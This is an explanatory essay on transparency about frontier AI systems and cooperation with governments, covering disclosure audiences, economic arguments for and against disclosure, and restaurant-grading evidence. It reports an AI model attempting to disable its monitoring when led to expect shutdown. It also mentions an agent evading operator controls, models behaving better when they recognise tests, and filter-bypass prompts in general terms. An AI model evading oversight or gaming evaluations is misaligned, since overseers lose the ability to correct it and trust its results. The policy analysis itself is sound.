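# Transparency about AI systems and cooperation between companies and governments on AI safety

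## What counts as transparency about an AI system, and who is to be told what?

Transparency about artificial intelligence (AI) means that people outside a company can get reliable information about the AI systems it builds and how it runs them. It was mostly a specialist subject until OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

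A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable AI systems. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. These companies know a good deal about their products that governments, researchers and customers do not. The policy debate is about whether they should disclose more of it, and whether they should work with governments, academics and civil society to make the systems safe. Supporters argue that outsiders cannot judge or reduce a risk they know nothing about. Opponents worry that some disclosures would help attackers or competitors, or that the burden of making them would outweigh the benefit. "Transparency" means several different things in this debate, and telling them apart requires knowing roughly how a model is made.

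### How developers make a model

A large language model is a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic. Each node in the network, usually called a neuron, takes in numbers from the nodes before it, multiplies each by a separate number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes on the total after a small adjustment. Text enters as numbers, and the network outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Leading models have billions or trillions of weights. Before training, the weights are random, so the output is random too.

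Bengio and colleagues divide AI development into stages. Developers first collect text, images and audio from across the internet, delete duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. In the next stage, pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts how a passage continues. If the passage is "The capital of France is", the training algorithm calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have made "Paris" more probable, then adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, whose processing power is known as "compute". The whole process costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system.

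A pre-trained model can continue a text but does not yet work well as an assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on examples from a particular field, reward answers that people prefer, and reward correct solutions to mathematics or programming problems that a computer can check. The company then builds a usable system around the model, with a chat window, web search, and filters on inputs and outputs. Finally, it releases the system to its own staff or to customers over the internet, or lets anyone download the model.

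Nobody in this process writes down the rules by which the model answers. When conventional software rejects a loan application, a programmer can look for the line that compares the applicant's income with a threshold. A language model has no such line. Its developer can print out every weight and log every multiplication that led to a particular answer, but the numbers carry no labels. Bengio and colleagues explain that a model spreads information across its neurons in a way that makes it hard for researchers to isolate the parts responsible for a given behaviour. If the model answers "Paris", the developer cannot tell from the log which of the billions of weights encode this piece of geography, or whether the answer would be the same if the user asked in Welsh. Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, still depends on large simplifying assumptions.

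Many recent models also write out intermediate text, a "chain of thought", before they answer. This text is useful evidence of how a model reached its answer, but it does not fully explain the answer, because the same unexplained arithmetic produces both. The text can become less reliable as evidence when developers train a model against a monitor's scores.

### What a company knows and what nobody knows

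An outsider may therefore lack information about an AI system either because the company withholds it or because nobody has it yet. Bengio and colleagues treat these as separate problems and point out that solving the second, scientific problem would leave the secrecy in place. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. But they cannot reliably explain a particular output, always predict what behaviours a new training run will produce, or give a robust numerical guarantee that a model will avoid a given harm.

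OpenAI's o1 model illustrates the limits of what a company can disclose. For o1, OpenAI published a system card, the report on capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards that usually accompanies a new model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics and policy experts prepared at the request of the state's governor, quotes one of the results. When testers led o1 to believe that its operators were monitoring it and would shut it down for acting on its goal, it tried to deactivate the monitoring 5% of the time. OpenAI could disclose that rate, but it could hardly have explained why the rate was 5%, because no reliable method exists for working that out from the model's weights.

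Some facts about AI systems that nobody yet knows would take fairly little work to discover. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. A developer that relied on the benchmarks could honestly have said it had nothing to disclose.

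*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that the value of transparency from developers "is naturally limited by the information these developers have". A rule that only makes companies publish what they know might even give them a reason to investigate less. To reduce ignorance as well as secrecy, the rule has to require companies to test their systems or let outsiders test them. The tobacco industry, which the report uses as a comparison, was a simpler case because the companies could have published their own research confirming that smoking was harmful.

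### The information and its audiences

The information itself falls into three groups: how the company made the model, how the model works and behaves, and how the company conducts itself. (The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scoring of developers, sorts its questions a little differently, along the supply chain from data to use.)

Information about how a model was made includes the sources of its data, who labelled the data, the compute used and the post-training methods. Companies already have nearly all of this in their records, so withholding it is a choice. They may have decent reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, or less decent ones, such as hiding the use of unlicensed material. The EU's AI Act and a California law, AB 2013, require companies to publish some information about training data. This data also matters for safety, since researchers have shown that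 filtering it can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biology.

Limits on knowledge matter most for disclosures about a model's workings and behaviour. Developers can measure behaviour, and can publish a model specification, a document that says how they intend the model to behave. How the model works internally is still largely a research problem. Even a published measurement needs some context before a reader can use it, such as how long the testers had with the model and whether the developer paid them. As a sign that clearer norms are necessary here, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a mathematics benchmark test of OpenAI's model o3 that Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran before the model's release.

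Conduct covers the decisions people make around the model. One example is a safety framework, a company's policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Conduct also includes the handling of incidents, the security of the weights and companies' internal use of their own models. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies run more capable systems in-house than the ones they sell. An outsider who knows everything about the released products therefore still has an outdated picture. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a list of facts that developers could report about internal use, including the use of models to do AI research. For released models, AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a review by the non-profit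 Partnership on AI of how well 13 providers document usage and report incidents.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* favours disclosure to the public in many cases, because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm. But rivals and criminals can also read whatever is made public. To limit that risk, a company can use tiered disclosure, giving its more sensitive information to fewer and more trusted recipients. Companies accepted a version of this in the commitments they signed at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, which combine public transparency with further detail for trusted actors such as their home governments.

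Three government bodies matter most. The first is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and writing from before June 2025 uses that name. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after President Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) summarises the order. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main point of contact for testing commercial systems. The second body, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is part of the British technology ministry. It tests models and researches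 their risks. CAISI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The third body, the EU AI Office, is a regulator within the European Commission. It supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act and can demand a developer's technical documentation, which covers how the company trained the model.

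Governments do not necessarily share what they learn. The Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. The White House had also withheld the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it completed in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Vetted auditors, academics and non-profit organisations form a middle group between governments and the public, with access that ordinary users lack. The best known is METR, a non-profit in California that measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can complete on their own. Commercial auditors may become more important. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for audits by an external firm, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*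 (2026).

Transparency can also extend to rival developers, since a company that discovers a new form of attack may want its competitors to know before the attackers move on to them. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. Few companies firmly promise to use such channels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 90% each for their promises to share information with peers and governments. It gave seven of the twelve companies 25% or less, often because they wrote only that they "may" or "aim to" share information.

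The grid below pairs each of the three groups of information with each of the four audiences. The two entries in italics are hypothetical because companies guard their training methods closely, and clear cases of disclosure only to auditors, or only to rivals, are hard to find.

| | The public | Governments | Vetted outsiders | Rival developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How the company made the model** | A summary of the training data | Technical documentation on training, which the EU AI Office can demand | *An auditor searches the training data for illegal images* | *A developer shows others how it filters dangerous biology out of its data* |
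| **How the model works and behaves** | The o1 system card, with the rate at which the model tried to disable oversight | CAISI's tests of models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release | Epoch AI's test of o3 in mathematics before release | Anthropic's promise, in the framework assessed in 2025, to share dangerous weapons-related capabilities with the Frontier Model Forum |
| **How the company conducts itself** | A safety framework | Notice that an AI agent has evaded its operator's controls | An external firm's audit under the White House accord | Amazon's promise to share threat patterns, and its responses to them, with other providers |

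CAISI's testing agreements with the three companies date from 2026 (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The notice about evasive agents is one of ten voluntary practices that three US agencies issued in October 2026 for incidents during training and testing (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, 2026).

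A company's disclosure can range from extensive to nonexistent depending on the subject and the audience. A developer might let CAISI examine every model but tell the public almost nothing, or publish a long system card but not disclose its incidents. Calling either developer "transparent" is not very informative without specifying what it discloses and to whom.

### Why open weights are not the same thing

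Some developers make their models more transparent by letting anyone download the weights, which are, in a sense, the model itself. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, modify it, and watch its internal activity as it works, which helps research on safety and security.

The downloader, however, gets a long list of unlabelled numbers that the developer could not explain either. The weights do not come with a list of the training data, the results of the company's internal tests, or an account of why the company judged the model safe to release. Bengio and colleagues describe a spectrum of release options, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, data and code are free to everyone without restriction. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, which many people call "open source", are in the middle because their weights are available but their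 training data and code are not. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, was released with its weights, data and code, though under a licence that restricts its use.

Companies' scores show that a developer can keep its model weights closed and still disclose more than one that releases them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers of open models were more transparent on average than developers of closed ones, but the open developers' scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points out of 100, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose flagship models were closed, averaged about 40, as calculated from the published averages.

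The choice to release weights also differs in kind from other disclosures, because a company cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. It can release other information in stages, such as by publishing more about its data each year or telling an auditor before the public. Lawmakers nevertheless treat openness as a partial substitute for disclosure. The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some transparency duties, except where a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The exemption changes little for a developer like IBM, which publishes the information anyway, but it removes some of the pressure on open developers that say little about how they built their models.

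## Why should developers disclose how their systems work?

There are several arguments for disclosure, and they support different kinds of disclosure. An argument from voters' rights gives a company a reason to publish the principles it trains its model to follow, but hardly any reason to show an auditor its test logs. An argument that safety claims are unreliable mainly supports showing an auditor the logs, rather than publishing the principles.

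### The people who bear the risk

The most common argument is that AI companies should share what they know about the dangers of their systems, because people need information about a danger to decide whether to accept it, avoid it or press for protection from it. AI could harm people who have no connection with the companies that build it, and those companies hold much of the information about the danger.

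Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for disclosure in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed that September. But they agreed that the most advanced research was increasingly happening inside a few companies that rarely published it, and that a company could build a system with world-changing capabilities largely in secret. Their main proposal was that a company tell the public when it first saw that a model had reached a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan, without revealing how. The US AI Safety Institute, renamed CAISI in 2025, could make the announcement without naming the company. Ball and Kokotajlo also wanted companies to publish "safety cases", written arguments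 that a model will behave as intended or at least will not cause a catastrophe. Companies could redact trade secrets, and no regulator would have to approve the document.

Supporters of disclosure often cite the oil industry as a precedent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recounts that researchers warned the American Petroleum Institute in 1968 that carbon dioxide could melt the ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil's own scientists later modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The report adds that AI companies do not necessarily share the oil companies' motives.

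The case for disclosure is also stronger for AI companies because outsiders can do less research on their own. Academic scientists had independently reached similar conclusions about the climate, and doctors had published evidence against cigarettes by the 1950s. Anyone with the right training could measure the atmosphere or follow a group of smokers. But nobody outside an AI company can test an unreleased model unless the company lets them. If the company keeps quiet, there may be no independent research to contradict it. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* similarly argues that if capabilities advance rapidly, transparency may be the only way for outsiders to find out whether companies are responding adequately.

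It is less clear what people can do with the information. A driver who learns that crashes are dangerous can put on a seat belt, but someone who learns that a model could help a terrorist make a virus gains no protection by switching to a different chatbot. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws the same contrast with seat belts, noting that individuals cannot really opt out of AI's effects on society. So this argument is strongest for information that people can use as voters, journalists or researchers, and weaker for safety labels aimed at customers.

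### What companies owe the public

Another argument would hold even if disclosure made nobody safer. The argument is that people with power over others owe them an account of how they use it, and that AI developers are gaining such power as governments and businesses come to rely on their systems. Developers therefore owe the public an account of what they are training those systems to do.

Ball and Kokotajlo wrote in TIME that people deserve to know the goals and principles of powerful AI systems "as a matter of basic democratic rights". In their worst case, only the companies, and perhaps the top of the American government, would know what the most capable systems could do. They considered that incompatible with a republican form of government.

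A person who pays for a chatbot chooses to use it, but a job applicant doesn't choose whether a prospective employer uses one to sort applications. A company therefore can't justify secrecy to everyone by replying that nobody has to use its product. It could more reasonably reply that its duty to explain itself has limits. Citizens are entitled to know which laws the police enforce and how many people they arrest, but not the names of police informants. Similarly, the public may be entitled to see a developer's model specification but not its weights or training methods.

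Publishing a specification of how a model should behave also helps people identify faults. If a chatbot refuses to discuss a candidate for office, a user can look up whether the developer intended that or whether it is a fault worth reporting. Ball and Kokotajlo expected that researchers could collect such faults and learn from them. The specification only describes what the developer intends, however, so someone still has to check whether the model behaves that way.

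### Claims that outsiders can check

A developer gains from calling its model safe whether or not the model is safe. If careful and careless developers would make the same claim, the claim alone gives outsiders no reason to believe it. To be believed, a developer has to supply evidence that a careless rival could not easily supply, which means disclosing enough for others to check the claim.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much checking matters. Suppose that half of all developers are careful, half are careless, and all of them claim to be careful. An outsider who hears the claim should still think it has a 50% chance of being true. Suppose an auditor then approves 90% of the careful developers and 20% of the careless ones. Out of 100 of each, that is 90 careful developers and 20 careless ones, so an approved developer has a 90 in 110 chance of being careful, or about 82%. If a lax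 auditor still approves 90% of the careful developers but also 80% of the careless ones, the chance is 90 in 170, or about 53%, which is barely better than having no audit.

Miles Brundage and colleagues developed this argument in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which surveys ways for developers to make "verifiable claims" about safety, security, fairness and privacy. For them, developers earn trust by providing evidence for what they claim. They add that verifiable claims are only part of trustworthy development, and that the existence and enforcement of relevant laws also matter greatly. Evidence that a model is dangerous does not by itself prevent a company from releasing it.

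*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adopts the same idea under the slogan "trust but verify". It also argues that disclosure is in companies' own interest, because a developer that publishes good safety practices and has them independently verified should be less exposed to lawsuits over safety than one with poor practices to hide.

Governments have the same difficulty with one another. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a proposal for managing the development of artificial general intelligence, envisages a "trustless" agreement between the United States and China, one that works even though neither side takes the other's word. The plan therefore has to specify who can see inside data centres and how soon they learn about training runs.

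None of this requires developers to publish everything. An auditor can reassure millions of people who never see the evidence, if they have good reason to trust the auditor.

### Evidence for lawmakers

Lawmakers need to know what AI systems can do and how companies control them before they can write good rules. Companies have much of that information. Without it, lawmakers may pass bad laws, but if they wait to learn it from accidents, they may act too late. On this argument, lawmakers should first require companies to disclose this information and then decide what else to require.

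An earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described an "evidence dilemma". Precautions based on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait, a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* presents disclosure as a way to ease this dilemma. Officials who know what safety measures companies already take can judge whether new rules would reduce risk further. They can also focus a small enforcement budget on the companies that most need attention.

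This argument appeals to people who disagree about regulation, because the evidence could prove either side right. Ball and Kokotajlo feared both that a misinformed public would pass harmful laws and that it would fail to pass necessary ones. Anthropic has also made the argument in *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, which proposes requirements for safety frameworks and system cards. The company reasoned that these could help policymakers determine whether further regulation was warranted.

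Outside evaluators can provide evidence too, but companies' restrictions slow them down. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that evaluators such as METR have to justify in advance everything they want to publish. The post, written just after months of work on a public assessment of the risk of losing control of AI, argues that full transparency about research would make rules far simpler to write and enforce.

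Asking for evidence before acting is risky because someone can always ask for more. Tobacco companies funded organisations that called for further studies, which made the science look less settled than it was. Lawmakers can guard against this by deciding beforehand how they would respond to the evidence. For example, if a disclosure law requires safeguards after a certain test result, companies cannot respond to that result merely by proposing more research.

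### The race to the top

The arguments so far are about why society should want disclosure. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has long argued that companies also have their own reasons to disclose. He restated this theory, which he calls the "Race to the Top", in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

A company that discloses its safety work can make its competitors' models safer as well as its own. When it publishes a better safety method, other developers can copy it. More responsible practices, if they are visible, attract recruits and sometimes customers, so competitors match them to avoid losing those people. Detailed public analyses of risk also help society oversee the whole industry.

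Amodei's evidence comes mostly from recruitment. When candidates tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since the companies compete for a small number of expert researchers. But Amodei's company benefits from the theory, and he doesn't say how many practices spread or failed to spread.

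Amodei acknowledges a tension in the strategy, because a company has more influence on its competitors when it is ahead of them, but getting ahead accelerates the whole field. He maintains that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, though he now also proposes legislation.

Under the theory, companies also have much more reason to publish good news than bad news. Publishing a new technique for detecting deception attracts recruits, but publishing an account of how the company ignored its own safety team puts them off. And a practice can attract people only if they can observe it.

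In *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene* (2009), the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants an incentive to stay clean, but that franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation. Hygiene still improved significantly when restaurants had to post official grades. Jin and Leslie concluded that reputation might be a poor substitute for full information.

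### Why a good company should not stay silent

Economists have a more general argument that markets can produce disclosure without any law. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. It relies on customers treating a company's silence as a bad sign. It is known as the unravelling argument because the best of the silent companies disclose first, then the best of those remaining, and so on.

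Suppose that companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Customers cannot see a company's score unless the company discloses it, so at first they treat every silent company as average, at 50. A company that scores 80 looks 30 points worse than it is if it stays silent, so it discloses, as does every other company above 50. Customers then realise that the companies still silent must score between 0 and 50, with an average of 25. Now a silent company that scores 40 looks worse than it is, so it discloses too.

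| Scores of the silent companies | What customers assume about them | Companies that now disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 50 | Those above 50 |
| 0 to 50 | 25 | Those above 25 |
| 0 to 25 | 12.5 | Those above 12.5 |
| 0 to 12.5 | 6.25 | Those above 6.25 |

Each round halves the silent group. After seven rounds, only companies that score below 0.8 are still silent, and eventually almost every company discloses.

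Developers' low scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index show that nothing like this has happened in AI. The argument holds only if disclosure costs developers little, and if customers can verify it, understand it, and notice when it is missing. Relaxing these assumptions changes the result a good deal.

Suppose first that disclosing harms a company as much as losing 10 points of reputation would, perhaps because it reveals something useful to competitors. Unravelling then stops at a score of 20. If every company below 20 is silent, customers rate the silent ones at 10. A company that scores exactly 20 could gain 10 points by disclosing, but the harm would cancel the gain. If the harm is equivalent to 30 points, every company below 60 stays silent, and at 50 points nobody discloses.

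Inattentive customers have a similar effect even when disclosure is free. If half of customers always assume that a silent company is average, unravelling stops at a score of about 33. If a company with that score stays silent, the inattentive customers rate it 50 and the others rate it about 17. Its average rating is then about 33, the same as if it had disclosed.

Disclosure has real costs for AI companies, but these are probably not the main obstacle to unravelling. Customers usually cannot verify a safety claim, so a company that deserves a safety score of 20 can describe itself much like one that deserves an 80. The information is also hard to interpret. Few customers could say whether o1's 5% rate of trying to disable its monitoring deserves a 30 or a 90.

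The argument also assumes that customers know the company has a score to disclose. An AI developer that discloses no score may not have run the test, and customers may give it the benefit of the doubt.

Finally, customers have to care about the quality in question. A software firm that buys access to a model wants to know how well it writes code, so developers advertise their models' scores on programming tests even though no law requires it. If the same model makes a biological attack slightly more likely, nearly all of the expected harm falls on others. The firm has little reason to pay more for a safer model, so the developer has little to gain from proving that its model is safer.

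Restaurants do not always disclose their hygiene grades voluntarily, even though their customers care a great deal about food poisoning. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of voluntary hygiene grades, found that the better A-grade restaurants sometimes left their grades undisclosed, while weaker A and stronger B restaurants disclosed theirs to stand out. It attributes this to "countersignalling", in which the best restaurants show confidence by not advertising their grades. If strong companies do this too, it is harder to infer from a company's silence that it has something to hide.

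### What happened when other industries had to disclose

If markets do not produce enough disclosure, the government can require it. Los Angeles restaurants provided the most famous test of whether such a requirement changes what companies do, and not just what they publish.

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month Los Angeles County had ordered restaurants to post the grade from their latest hygiene inspection in their windows. Inspectors had been visiting for years, but customers had not seen the results displayed so prominently.

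In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie found that restaurants' inspection scores rose by about 5% after hygiene grade cards were introduced. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue had not responded to its hygiene score, but afterwards an A grade brought in 5% more revenue than a B. The cards had almost as much effect on hygiene in cities where displaying them was optional, which seems to support the unravelling argument. But Jin and Leslie pointed out that those restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory soon.

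Scores might have risen because inspectors became more generous once a bad grade could hurt a business, rather than because kitchens became cleaner. So Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness. They compared the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California, and used other digestive disorders as a second comparison. They estimated that the grade cards reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

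Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited this result in 61% of the adoption debates that Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader identified. But when they re-examined the result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), they concluded that it was wrong.

The original hospital data began in 1995. Ho and colleagues extended the series back to 1983 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state just before the study period. Contamination at a single large egg ranch appeared to be the major cause. Infections were already falling across southern California when Los Angeles introduced the grade cards. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell from 20.0 to 16.1 cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles, and from 20.3 to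 12.0 in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, applying Jin and Leslie's statistical model to the other southern counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, although none had. The model produced a spurious effect about as large as the one in Los Angeles. When they compared Los Angeles directly with its southern neighbours, and let foodborne and other digestive illnesses follow separate trends, the effect of the grades disappeared.

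Jin and Leslie defended their conclusion in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply* (2019). They still found that admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California. They conceded that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but the outbreak is a better explanation, because Ho and colleagues found no significant sign of such spillovers and the decline began about three years before any restaurant displayed a card.

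Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on revenue and inspection scores, and those results may well be right. But without the hospital data, there is much less reason to think the higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens rather than more lenient inspectors. The same doubt applies to any AI disclosure rule whose success is measured by published scores. Developers could raise those scores by making their models safer, by training them to pass the specific tests, or by choosing easier tests.

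The dispute also affects a leading theory of when disclosure rules work. According to Ho and colleagues, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil presented restaurant grades in 2007 as the model of "targeted transparency". A grade is simple, and customers see it when they are deciding where to eat. Fung, Graham and Weil relied only on the Los Angeles evidence for that example, so the theory has lost its best proof that such a rule improves health.

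Still, some evidence suggests that presentation matters. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with San Francisco and the review website Yelp to put hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A prominent warning about the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

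Disclosure has had mixed results in other industries. Ho and colleagues cite research showing that report cards on nursing homes led patients to choose better homes, but only minimally. Published school grades affected house prices at first, but mattered less as people saw how much the grades fluctuated. Report cards on heart surgery did harm because they gave hospitals a reason to be selective about which patients they treated. An AI developer might similarly avoid tests that its model is likely to fail.

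These studies are mostly about consumers choosing between products, where the case for AI disclosure is weakest. They provide little evidence on whether seeing a company's internal tests helps a legislator write a better law or an auditor catch a false claim. But they strengthen the case for requiring particular tests and having someone other than the developer check the results. A rule that relies on developers' own tests is closer to letting restaurants grade themselves than to the Los Angeles system, in which inspectors went into the kitchens.

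## What can be lost by disclosing?

An AI developer that discloses a great deal may give away valuable research or help someone misuse its model. Other objections are that tests stop working once they are published, that disclosure reassures people who should stay worried, and that small companies cannot afford it. Some of these objections come from companies that would rather not be watched, but they may still be right.

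### Help for attackers

A thorough safety report describes what dangerous things a model can do and where its safeguards are weak, which attackers also want to know. If a company publishes a prompt that gets past its filters, anyone can paste it into the chat window.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 describes a weakness that an attacker could have used. Anthropic runs classifiers, filters that are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging. Anthropic concluded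 that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors that supplied the contractors. When it later searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse.

If Anthropic had known about the gap and published it in January 2026, terrorists could have learned from the report where to apply for work. By August the gap was closed and the same facts were mostly harmless. The danger of misuse is therefore often a reason to delay disclosure rather than withhold it permanently. But delay is also risky, because other developers may have the same gap and not know to look for it. Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that others will check. A company can warn its rivals privately, give them time to look, and then tell the public.

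Delaying disclosure does not help when nobody can fix the danger. If a model can explain how to make a toxin and people have already downloaded its weights, the developer cannot add a filter to their copies. The developer can still report the danger without giving details, since a legislator needs to know that a model gives substantial help with a weapon but hardly needs to know which step it helps with.

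### Tests that developers train for

Once a developer publishes the questions in a safety test, the test may stop measuring safety. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions on some subject. If half of the test's questions leak into the training data and the model learns the answers to all of them, it will score 80% without being any better at the subject.

Developers can unintentionally train a model on a published test, because the text they collect from the internet may include it. Their own tests can also get into the training data. The Next Web reports that this happened with some of Anthropic's evaluations, and that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly.

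Publishing the exact test scenarios would presumably also make them easier for later models to recognise, and a model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work, and worried that this "evaluation awareness" had weakened the results. It also noted some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

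These are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but not the results. A developer can publish the score, a description of the test and a few sample questions without revealing the rest. Readers still cannot tell whether the hidden questions are any good, so someone outside the company needs to see them.

### Seeing without controlling

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) sets out ten limitations of transparency and criticises the assumption that being able to see a system is enough to understand and control it. If this criticism is right, disclosure could do harm by satisfying people who would otherwise have demanded something more useful.

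Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of software that schedules shop workers' shifts. Retailers wanted efficiency, so programmers wrote software that spread labour out as much as possible, which left workers with erratic hours and double shifts. If the retailer published the code, a worker might learn why she had to work on Tuesday morning and again on Tuesday night, but she would still have to work both shifts. To change her hours, she would need some power over the goals the retailer sets for the software.

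The public may also depend on experts to interpret what it sees. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* argues that transparency about the algorithms governments use can create this dependence, even though it is meant to empower people. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Most voters will learn about it from someone else, if at all.

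A published assessment can also be wrong. When Anthropic issued its first Risk Report in February 2026, the gap in its biological filters was still open, and the report did not cover the contractor platforms as a source of risk. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low", so people who had relied on the original rating had been somewhat too confident.

But they know this only because Anthropic published a second report. If it had published neither report, they would not have seen the misleading rating, but they also would not have known that the filters had been off for eleven months. *Seeing without knowing* is a good argument against treating publication as a substitute for rules about what companies may do, but a poor one for publishing less, since hiding scheduling software from workers gives them no more power over it. *Socially meaningful transparency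 in data-based systems* more constructively treats the limits of transparency as "openings" for accounts that different groups of people can use.

### What the paperwork costs

Writing and checking disclosures takes skilled people a long time. METR began its official review of one section of Anthropic's February report on 6 March 2026 and delivered the final versions on 27 April. An earlier review involved more than two dozen questions to the company.

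Much of this cost is the same whatever the size of the company. If a disclosure law costs every developer $2 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of it on compliance, while one with $10 million spends 20%. The law would then protect large companies from small competitors, which is one reason critics suspect self-interest when large companies support regulation.

Legislators can largely avoid this by exempting small developers, since a company with the money to train a leading model can also afford to write a report about it. The exemption would also cover a small company that made a downloaded model more dangerous at little expense, but the law could require such a company to report a few basic facts instead of 186 pages.

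Disclosure also takes up the time of large companies' safety staff, who could otherwise be improving the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that, with more time, two criticisms of its August report would have been worth addressing in more detail. Requiring longer reports does not necessarily give readers more of the information they need.

### Trade secrets

Suppose a developer spends $50 million on experiments and discovers a way to train models at half the cost. If it has to publish the method, its rivals get the same saving without paying for the experiments, and the developer may decide not to run such experiments again.

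According to an old argument in economics, associated with Joseph Schumpeter, companies find it worthwhile to look for new ideas because they can gain a temporary monopoly on them. On this view, a rule against secrecy would make existing ideas cheaper to use but might lead to fewer new ones. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) considers how much this matters.

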